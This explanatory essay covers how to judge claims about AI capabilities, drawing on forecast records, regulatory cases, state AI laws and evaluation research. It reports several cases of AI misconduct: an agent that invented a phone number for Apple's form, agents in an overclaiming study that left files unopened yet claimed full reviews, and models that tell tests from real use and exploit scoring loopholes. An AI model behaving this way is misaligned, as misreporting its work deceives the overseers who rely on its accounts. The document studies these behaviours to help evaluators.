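Well-known people rarely attach probabilities to their predictions, which makes the predictions hard to score. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious within five years deep learning is going to do better". AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades public predictions, marks this prediction as missed because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023.

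That is a good reason to reject the advice, but it doesn't test the technical claim, because hospitals could need more radiologists even if software read scans better than they did. To score the technical claim, we would need to know which scans Hinton meant and what counted as "better". If we take "completely obvious" to mean 95% and count the whole prediction as false, the squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.90.

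Elon Musk's April 2019 prediction about self-driving cars is easier to score because it had a number and a date. Musk said that "next year for sure" Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road. It did not, and more than six years later Tesla was celebrating a million miles driven without a safety monitor in the car.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it. The ledger lists the 90% prediction as missed. That is surely right if Amodei meant all the code in the world, but a defender could say he meant code at companies like Anthropic. Nobody can score the twelve-month claim, because "may" is compatible with any outcome.

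Todd's review found that AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic over the past 18 months, but only slightly. A reader who took "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. This correction is useful for claims about software, but it would have helped little with Musk's predictions about robotaxis. It also rests on a short period and Todd's own informal grading.

Sceptics have also been confidently wrong. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that followed. Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. If Marcus meant a 5% chance, his squared gap is 0.90, the same as Hinton's.

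Many sceptical statements describe what models can do at the time rather than predict what they will do later. People who mocked language models a few years ago for failing to multiply numbers reliably were describing a real weakness. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that top human forecasters were still well ahead of any language model on questions about politics and society. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) still thinks this was probably true at the time, but now considers the models close to human performance. His earlier judgment shouldn't count as a failed prediction, but it would be a mistake to keep quoting it as if it were current.

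### Mistakes in judging a record

People remember spectacular failures better than modest successes, and some lists of predictions have the same bias. The AI Forecast Ledger had settled five predictions by September 2026, and only one had come true. But it selects "the loudest public predictions about AI", so we can learn little about ordinary predictions from its 20% success rate. The annual State of AI Report publishes every forecast it has made since 2018. Of 69, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The full list is a clear improvement, although the report picks its own questions and grades its own forecasts. A hit rate also ignores difficulty, so a cautious author could reach 100% by making only easy predictions, such as that developers will release new models.

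Careful surveys can have trouble with wording too. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises the Institute's panel for reporting the answers to one question as if they had answered another. The organisers corrected the wording but maintained that their main findings stood. The panel's forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI) could easily be misreported in a similar way. The experts forecast when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, and their median answer was 2050. A headline that gave 2050 as the year experts expect AGI would leave out the condition that most of the panel must agree it exists.

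Perhaps the most tempting mistake is to assume that a good record on one kind of claim carries over to another. The superforecasters in a 2022 tournament had earned that title by forecasting geopolitics, but they gave AI only a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold. General pessimism about technology doesn't explain this, because they were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions also had no clear relation to their beliefs about the risk of human extinction. Marcus was right to distrust Google's edited Gemini video in 2023, but that took a different skill from forecasting AI's progress in mathematics.

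EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million forecasts from four platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

The same caution applies to AI systems that make forecasts. When the Institute's panel estimated when AI would beat the best human forecasters, the superforecasters' median was 2028, the experts' 2030 and the public's 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in how people read these results. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that by November 2026 AI equalled or beat top humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers don't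 yet know how far that success extends to conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. A minister choosing between two policies needs answers to conditional questions.

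## Can law make capability claims more truthful?

A developer whose predictions keep failing may lose readers' trust, but that does it little harm if investors have already invested. Fines, lawsuits and prison sentences can make false claims riskier. If some developers then keep quiet when their products don't work, the claims developers still make become better evidence.

In the earlier example, the minister thought a developer would announce a billing agent with probability 0.9 if the agent worked and 0.6 if it didn't. Suppose 0.4 of that 0.6 comes from deliberate exaggeration and 0.2 from honest mistakes. A penalty can deter exaggeration, but it won't deter a developer that believes its own claim. It may also frighten some developers with working agents into silence. Starting from 30%, her belief after an announcement would be:

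| Effect of the penalty | Announced if the agent works | Announced if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Her belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 39% |
| Deters half of the exaggeration | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 | 49% |
| Deters all of it | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 66% |
| Deters all of it and a third of the true claims | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 56% |

A company that cares only about money will be deterred only if it expects to lose more than it gains. If a false claim would bring in $5 million and regulators catch one such claim in ten, the penalty has to exceed $50 million.

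### Penalties for "AI washing"

American regulators and lawyers use the term "AI washing" for exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, settled charges against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. FinanceFeeds' *SEC sues Delphia and Global Predictions* quotes Delphia's claim that it used "collective data" to make its AI "smarter" at predicting which companies would succeed. The SEC (2024) found that both firms had advertised uses of AI that didn't exist. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the charges, according to Kramer Levin's *SEC Takes Action Against AI Washing*.

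Presto Automation sold software that took spoken orders at drive-through restaurants. *SEC Enforcement Announces First “AI Washing” Case Against a Public Company* (2025) explains that for a time another company owned and ran the speech recognition in every installed unit, and that Presto didn't disclose this. Presto later claimed that its own version removed the need for human order-takers, although people had to step in on most orders. The SEC charged Presto in January 2025 under a provision that covers careless misstatements as well as deliberate ones. Perera (2025) reports in *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product* that the settlement involved no money.

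The charges against Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, are much more serious. According to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger*, he raised over $42 million after telling investors that AI completed purchases without human involvement. The SEC alleges that he claimed automation rates above 90% when the true rate was "essentially zero", and that he kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to complete the test purchases (Holland & Knight, 2025). If this is true, investors who asked to see the app working would have been shown purchases completed by engineers. The Department of Justice has also brought criminal charges, alleging that he told employees to keep the automation rate secret.

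The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, launched Operation AI Comply in September 2024 with five cases against a tool for writing fake reviews, an "AI lawyer" service, and several companies that promised customers an income from AI-run online shops. According to Everything-PR (2026), a public relations trade site, the standard in these cases is that a company must have competent and reliable evidence for a claim before making it. A company could therefore break the rule even if its claim later proves true. DoNotPay, which sold the "AI lawyer", paid $193,000 after the FTC said it had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer.

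One FTC case closely resembles a dispute over a benchmark. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC said independent tests on general writing found it 53% accurate, little better than chance. Workado had to stop making accuracy claims that it couldn't support.

The cases have continued under a new administration. In January 2026 the FTC settled with the remaining defendants in the Growth Cave case, whom it accused of falsely promising income, and barred them from selling business opportunities (Mondaq, *FTC Updates*, 2026). Air AI and its owners accepted a similar ban in March. Cox Media and two other defendants agreed to pay $930,000 over claims that AI could target advertisements using conversations picked up by people's devices, according to the website Record of Record. The FTC alleged that the technology did not do this, so the companies had apparently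 exaggerated an ability that most people would find alarming.

The FTC set aside its order against Rytr, the maker of the review-writing tool, in December 2025. But that case was about what customers might do with the tool, not whether Rytr had exaggerated its abilities. Fleischaker (2026) concludes in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* that enforcement against misleading AI claims has not softened.

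### Why the largest developers rarely appear

None of these cases is about whether a leading AI developer exaggerated what its models can do. The law firm Benesch describes an FTC inquiry into Alphabet, Meta, Snap and OpenAI, but that inquiry concerned the risks of chatbots to children, and the FTC had not filed a complaint. The absence of such cases doesn't show that the leading developers are always accurate, because regulators have mostly pursued claims that a company's own records could disprove, such as claims about who owned the software or how many purchases it completed.

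A claim like OpenAI's that Astra was the world's most intelligent model is harder to challenge. American courts treat vague boasts as "puffery", which a reasonable buyer wouldn't rely on, and nobody could agree on a test that would prove this one false. OpenAI's claim that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 was specific, but Astra did achieve that score, so a regulator would have to show that not mentioning the custom adapter in the opening misled people in a way that mattered to them.

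A 1995 law gives predictions separate protection. Investors generally can't win a suit over a listed company's forecast if the company attached meaningful warnings, or if they can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. A company that says its agent "will do most office work within two years" therefore risks much less than one that says the agent does such work now. Without this protection, companies might stop publishing forecasts, but because of it, readers should discount a forecast more than a specific claim about the present.

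### What AI laws require developers to say about danger

Three American states have passed laws about the most powerful models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Their main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Each developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. When it releases a model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, all of which can go in a system card.

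The laws also forbid a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk". The wording is almost identical in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

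A developer would therefore break the law if it falsely denied that its model could help build a biological weapon or, in principle, if it invented such a danger for publicity. But the laws would not cover a false claim that an agent does a week of engineering work, and all three exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
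|---|---|---|---|
| Risk summaries with new models | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027 |
| Published framework | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Maximum fine for a false statement | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from January 2028 |

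Only a state's attorney general can seek these fines, and only from large frontier developers, although the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller ones. Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of about $65 billion a year in September, or $1 million every eight minutes. The fine alone is a weak deterrent, though a public lawsuit could hurt such a company far more by reducing trust in it.

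Earlier drafts of the California and New York laws were stricter. Amendments cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The California State Assembly had considered a version with annual outside audits from 2030. New York also dropped audits from its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law firm Cooley (2026) suggests that Illinois may have begun a new phase of regulation in which outsiders verify what developers disclose.

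Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers that sign the safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models. The report should describe the model's capabilities, justify the decision to release it, and include random samples of its inputs and outputs from testing. Random samples make it harder for developers to show regulators only the most reassuring answers. But signing is voluntary, and the public may see only a summary of the report.

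### What a stock market listing changes

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. American investors can sue over a material false statement or omission in such a filing without proving that the company meant to mislead them. The 1995 protection for forecasts doesn't cover a company's first public sale of shares, though courts can still consider the company's warnings. Investors can't win a suit just because a sincere opinion turned out to be wrong, but the Supreme Court held in 2015 that an opinion can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis.

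Investors can also seek much more than the states' fines. If a company sold $20 billion of shares and the price fell by 10% when a false claim came to light, they could seek up to $2 billion. A specific claim about what a model can do now therefore deserves a smaller discount in a share filing than in a launch video.

Warnings in a filing are different, because they protect the company. Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. If Anthropic left out a danger that later reduced the share price, investors could sue, while an unnecessary warning does it little harm. The company would probably include this one whether it thought the danger was large or remote, so the warning should barely change a reader's estimate of what the models can do.

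Securities law also protects only investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. The state AI laws have the opposite emphasis and explicitly exclude a fall in share value from the damage they count.

### Boilerplate, silence and auditors who want to be rehired

Companies may respond to disclosure rules with so many standard warnings that readers can't find the important ones. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words, while Meta's had 15,600. At 250 words a minute, Anthropic's would take more than four and a half hours to read.

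A long disclosure can still be useful, because a lawyer or a rival can search it for the few specific statements. American appeals courts have held that a company can mislead investors by warning that something "may" happen when it already has. Anthropic's statement that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI speeding up AI research could therefore mislead investors if the company's own evidence showed that it had already done so. Laws can also require facts that are hard to turn into boilerplate, such as test results. Illinois requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make it easier to compare results across models.

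Liability could also make developers say less, which would be more troubling. A commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* argues that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Silence would then be harder to interpret. In the minister's example, a developer's silence would lower her belief that its agent works from 30% to 5% if the penalty deterred only exaggeration, but only to 18% if it also deterred a third of the true claims.

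The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith should reassure honest developers. The largest developers can't avoid the subject entirely, because they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, but they could still say less in interviews and research papers. They could also underclaim by testing a model half-heartedly and accurately reporting that it failed. None of the three laws sets a standard for elicitation, so courts may have to decide whether relying on a weak test was "reasonable under the circumstances".

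Audits could catch some of this, but in Illinois the developer will choose and pay the auditor. The law forbids either to have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result, but an auditor may still want to be hired again next year. The developer can also restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, and the report it sends to the state may contain redactions.

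Even a dependent auditor will see more than the public does. The law gives auditors access to unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, so they can check whether a summary left out an inconvenient result. They assess compliance and aren't there to repeat the capability tests, but one of the requirements they must check is the ban on false statements.

Legislators could also change who picks the auditor. In Gujarat, India, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned pollution auditors paid from a central fund, while others chose and paid their own. The assigned auditors also had their work rechecked and later earned bonuses for accuracy. They reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. AI capabilities are harder to measure than pollution, but an auditor chosen and paid by an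 AI company has the same incentive to please its client.

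## How can evaluators and policymakers reach a calibrated estimate?

Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028, and even then the auditors won't repeat developers' capability tests. Ministers and evaluators will have to go on estimating for themselves what a system can do. No procedure guarantees that their estimates will be calibrated, but this one guards against the commonest errors:

1. Restate the claim so that a test could prove it false.
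2. Ask what the claimant would have published if the claim were false.
3. Choose a starting estimate from how similar systems have done, before giving the announcement any weight.
4. Look for evidence that the claimant didn't select.
5. Correct for whatever makes the claim too high, and separately for whatever makes it too low.
6. Give a range, and say how confident you are in it.
7. Write down what would change the estimate, and when to look at it again.

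The starting estimate comes early in the list because people who begin with the announced figure tend to adjust it too little. The claimant's track record can inform the starting estimate. Upward corrections need a separate entry because a reader who corrects only downwards will underclaim.

### Does the test match the claim?

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, is most useful for restating a claim. It recommends asking what exactly a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. The match depends partly on whether the claim is about a criterion, such as arithmetic accuracy, which people can measure directly, or a construct, such as intelligence, which they can't. A test of sums can show that a model would make a good calculator, but it is poor evidence that the model is intelligent.

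The guide's main example is GPQA, a respected benchmark of hard multiple-choice science questions. Companies have used such scores to claim "graduate-level reasoning", which is a construct. Validity is the degree to which the evidence supports a particular reading of a score, so the same score can be valid evidence for one claim and not for another. Test designers commonly distinguish several kinds:

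| Kind of validity | What to ask about a GPQA score |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the questions cover what graduate scientists reason about, such as how to design an experiment? |
| Criterion | Do models with higher scores also do better at something measurable, such as finding errors in laboratory reports? |
| Construct | Does the score reflect reasoning, or could a model get it by recalling facts and ruling out unlikely answers? |
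| External | Would the model do as well on new questions, or without a list of answers to choose from? |
| Consequential | What would happen if a ministry relied on the score, for instance to let the model screen research grants? |

A high GPQA score is strong evidence that a model can answer hard multiple-choice science questions. Each broader claim about the model needs separate evidence.

A claim can be true even when the test cited for it is a poor match. In September 2025, Stanford HAI warned against treating success on Olympiad problems as proof of expert-level mathematical reasoning, which also takes common sense and adaptability. That was sound advice about the evidence, but a reader who took it as a forecast that AI would remain far below professional mathematicians would have been badly wrong within a year.

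### A few long tasks, studied closely

Evaluators can make tests more like real use by giving an agent a real job and watching what it does. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that use one or a few long tasks, usually with real services or customers. People may step in when something irrelevant to the test blocks the agent, and researchers read its logs closely instead of relying on a single score.

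Benchmarks can overstate or understate what an AI system can do. If a task is precise enough to score automatically, developers can also train a model to do it, so the model may do well on the test without being as good at similar real work. But an agent may fail a benchmark task it could otherwise do because a website asks it to prove that it is human.

For their own test, the researchers asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the paperwork, which included security certificates, a published privacy policy and Apple's questionnaires. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later.

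People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent lost track of where it had stored some login details. The run cost about $1,000, of which building and submitting the app cost $25. The agent spent nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being asked, it found a cheaper way to check, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

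A pass-or-fail score would have hidden several problems. When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent invented one instead of asking. The app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its picture in the store has formatting errors. The test therefore supports the claim that an agent can get a simple app through Apple's review with very little help, but not the claim that the app will be good.

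The result is more credible because of who reported it. Kapoor and a co-author, Arvind Narayanan, also write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, where they doubt that agents can yet do open-ended research, but here they reported that an agent had done better than many sceptics would expect.

Evaluators who study each trial more closely can run fewer of them. A single success can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that an agent succeeds only 5% of the time. Ten successes in ten trials would rule out any rate below about 74%. More trials would be affordable at $25 per app, but each would also take up the time of Apple's reviewers, which is why the researchers stopped their two rehearsals before submission.

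Such tests can't rank models either unless they are repeated, because the same agent may vary more from run to run than two agents differ from each other. People can also disagree about what one success shows. Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler could compile the core of the Linux operating system. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics compared it with what a good compiler engineer would produce. Kapoor and colleagues recommend stating in advance which capability a test measures, which would have settled much of that argument. They also recommend reporting every human intervention and the full cost, and publishing the logs.

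### Longer tasks are harder to measure

METR's time horizons, by contrast, depend on many runs. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task and estimates the horizon from a curve relating the agent's success rate to how long skilled people took. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent takes, which is usually much less time than a person would need.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a 27-hour horizon on a new, harder set of tasks and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them. Faisal's headline rounded the horizon up to a "week's worth" of work, though 27 hours is about three and a half eight-hour days.

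The new tests also included work that a computer can't easily score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at this kind of work. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Citing only the lack of useful designs leaves out this progress.

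AI performance on long tasks is difficult to measure because testers need people to do the tasks too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, considers 50 tasks that each take 32 hours. Having two people attempt each one would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), contractors needed eight hours or less for most of the tasks behind the original horizons. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

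Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, shows how hard it is to interpret a measurement near such a limit. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. A few weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous model, and Cotra decided the forecast was much too low. But the 95% interval for the new estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. November's figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast. It comes from harder tasks, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests the January range was better than it looked in March.

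Statisticians also disagree with METR about the time-horizon scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who extends the early trend in a straight line may be assuming that equal multiples are equally difficult.

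One known error makes models look weaker than they are. METR bases a task's length on the people who completed it and ignores those who tried and failed, so it probably underestimates how hard some tasks are for people. ErnestScribbler found that counting the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, so a 27-hour horizon would become roughly 35 to 40 hours. But METR's testers were new to the projects, which lengthens their times and makes the models look better.

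Finally, models have become harder to test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the scoring. METR uses software to look for such cheating and then has several people check the suspicious runs, which takes time that evaluators don't always have.

### How independent are the evaluators?

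METR (2026) was only partly independent when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. It took no payment and drafted the summary itself. But Anthropic limited METR's access to the model to ten business days. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary, which it published in its system card after METR approved the final text.

Ten business days is a short time to evaluate a model. METR estimates that measuring a time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment breaks and faulty tasks need repair. METR used five tasks for Opus 5.5 and called the evaluation preliminary. Readers should trust METR's approval of the text but assume that a longer test might have found more.

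METR had different terms for the assessment of AI research at Anthropic that the company redacted so heavily. It had secured the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether any finding depended on the missing material. It was also free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk. Readers still can't check the reasoning, but they know how much of it they haven't seen. Without the right to disclose redactions, an evaluator might have had to publish a report that looked complete.

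An evaluator that refuses payment has one less incentive to please a developer, but it still needs the developer's permission to test the next unreleased model. METR reduces the risk of selective reporting by publishing every time horizon it is confident in once the model is public. It doesn't have the staff to test every model, so a missing result doesn't necessarily mean a bad one.

Evaluators have the most freedom once a model is on sale. The researchers who tested the iPhone app, for example, could buy access to Claude like any other customer. But by then their findings come too late to affect the decision to release the model. Kapoor and colleagues want developers to give outsiders earlier access and to promise not to take action against them when a safety test breaks the terms of service. An honest developer would give up little by making that promise, and evaluators could then report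 bad news with less fear of reprisal.

### When agents report on their own work

Evaluators increasingly rely on AI agents to read documents and check code. These agents are another interested source, because training may have rewarded them for appearing to finish a job. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files and report how they had done it. In one task, the agent had to decide whether a payment service was ready for release. The researchers then compared each report with the computer's record of which files the agent had opened.

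The standard was lenient. An agent got credit for a file if it had seen a single line unique to that file, and every collection was small enough for the model to handle. Agents still left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap.

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects it missed |
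|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 77% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a full review | 409 | 58% |

The agents that admitted they had not opened everything missed the most defects, but their users knew the review was incomplete. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects 1.8 times as often as those that opened everything.

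If every agent that opened all the files also said so, the claim would have a likelihood ratio of only 1 ÷ 0.53, or about 1.9, because agents made the same claim in 53% of the incomplete runs. Fewer than half of the reviews described as complete would be complete.

These rates don't apply to all work by agents. The study had only five tasks, and the researchers made the collections large and complicated partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks by trying them on Claude Opus, and another Claude model judged the reports. Newer models have since replaced several of those they tested. But for each of the 12 models, more than half of the incomplete reports were misleading, and more capable models were no more honest about their gaps. Telling agents to share the work with other agents led them to open more files, but most of the reviews that remained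 incomplete were still misleading.

An evaluator who uses agents should compare their reports with the logs. Claims about how often agents succeed at real work need the same check. OpenAI's success rates depend on an AI classifier, so a reader should ask whether the classifier checks what the agent did or only what the agent reported.

### From an announced 80% to a range

Suppose a developer announces that its new agent completes 80% of week-long software tasks, and a minister wants to know how many such jobs on her department's list it would finish. She restates the claim as a prediction that a trial could prove false: on a job from the list that would take a skilled programmer about 40 hours, the agent will produce acceptable work 80% of the time, in a single run and with no more than an hour of a colleague's help. In a trial of 20 jobs, the agent would have only a 1% chance of finishing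 11 or fewer if the claim were true.

She then asks what the developer would have published if the agent were worse. According to an appendix, the 80% figure includes every task where at least one of three attempts passed an automatic test. On the first attempt alone, the rate was 65%. If the agent had done worse, the developer could have allowed ten attempts or announced the agent's results on day-long tasks, so she would probably have seen an impressive number either way.

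For a starting estimate, she looks at other agents. If an agent's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, a curve like METR's gives

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^0.86)

where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% horizon. With a horizon of 27 hours, the best public models should complete about 42% of tidy 40-hour tasks. An agent that completed 80% of them would have a horizon of 200 hours, which would put it about ten months ahead of the trend. Even Mythos Preview was only about seven months ahead of its trend when it stood out at writing exploits. The 65% in the appendix implies a lead of about six months, which is much easier to believe.

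Results from ordinary use are lower. The 46% that Udinmwen reported for OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks would mean about 8% for 40-hour tasks on the same curve. That is probably too low for the minister, because research is harder than most of her department's jobs and her staff can help the agent. The 42% is too high, because METR's tasks are tidier than hers. She starts from 25%, halfway between the two.

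Nobody outside the company has tested this agent, so for now she has to correct the developer's own figure. She makes a pessimistic, a middle and an optimistic guess at each step:

| | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced success rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Counting only the first attempt | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| If the department would accept 50%, 65% or 80% of the work that passes the tests | 30% | 42% | 56% |
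| If 40%, 60% or 80% of those successes would survive vaguer instructions and older code | 12% | 25% | 45% |
| If a colleague's help would rescue 5%, 15% or 25% of the failures | 16% | 37% | 59% |

The last correction raises the estimate. The developer didn't let its agent ask questions, but the minister's staff would answer them, and in the iPhone test a single reminder got the agent going again. Without this correction, her middle estimate would have been 25%.

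The range from 16% to 59% is too wide because it assumes that all four guesses are wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely. Changing one guess at a time moves the middle estimate by about 2, 5, 7 and 7 points. If the errors are independent, squaring these numbers, adding them and taking the square root gives about 11 points either way, or a range of roughly 26% to 48%.

She now has estimates of 25% from other agents and 37% from the corrected announcement. She settles on about 30% and thinks there is a four-in-five chance that the true rate is between 20% and 45%. Although the developer told no lies, its announced figure of 80% raised her estimate by only about five points.

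Finally, she writes down what would change her mind. Her staff will choose 20 jobs before they see the agent, and they will judge the work without relying on the agent's own reports. If the true rate is 30%, the agent has about a 0.5% chance of finishing 12 or more. A result that good would show that she had discounted the claim far too much. She should also revisit the estimate soon, because if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best public models will go from 27 hours to 40 in about two months.

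### Acting on a claim without believing it

The minister can find the agent useful without believing the 80%. Suppose a programmer's 40 hours cost $4,000, while a run of the agent costs $500 plus $500 of staff time to help it and check its work. A run pays for itself if the agent succeeds more than 25% of the time ($1,000 ÷ $4,000), so at 30% it is just worth trying. But if the agent hides gaps in its work and checking takes another four hours, the total rises to $1,400 and the agent has to succeed more than 35% of the time. Her decision could therefore depend on whether the agent reports honestly on its own work.

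The probability needed to justify acting on a claim can be much lower when the claim warns of a danger. Suppose a developer warns that its next model will let amateurs shut down hospital computers. Preparing the hospitals costs 1 unit, and an attack on unprepared hospitals would cost 20. If *p* is the probability that the warning is right, doing nothing has an expected cost of 20*p*, so preparing has the lower expected cost whenever *p* is above 1/20, or 5%. A minister who thinks the warning has a 10% chance of being right should prepare, even though she thinks it is probably wrong.

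Developers have acted on this reasoning. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons. Adding the safeguards was reasonable without proof that the models could give such help, so the safeguards shouldn't be cited as proof that they could.

The 5% threshold assumes that preparation prevents all of the damage. If it prevents only half, it saves 10 units instead of 20, and the threshold rises to 10%. Preparing can also cost more than it seems to. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts too early may get stuck with measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. If a hasty law raised the cost of preparing to 5 units, the threshold would be 25%, even if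 preparation prevented all the damage.

A low threshold for action also means that interested parties can change a decision with weak evidence. Suppose a minister puts the danger at 4% and so won't prepare. If a company that sells security software then issues a warning with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, her estimate rises only to 5.9%, but that is enough to make her prepare. She can protect herself by recording her estimate and her threshold before she hears the pitch, and by treating any estimate close to the threshold as a reason to commission a test. She can also favour measures that would be useful even if the warning is wrong, such as backing up the hospitals' records.

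Some decisions need far more confidence. Before dismissing the department's programmers, the minister would need to be more than 90% sure that the agent can replace them if dismissing them would save 1 unit when she is right and lose 9 when she is wrong. An agent that probably finishes about 30% of their jobs may be worth a trial, but it gives her no reason to dismiss them.
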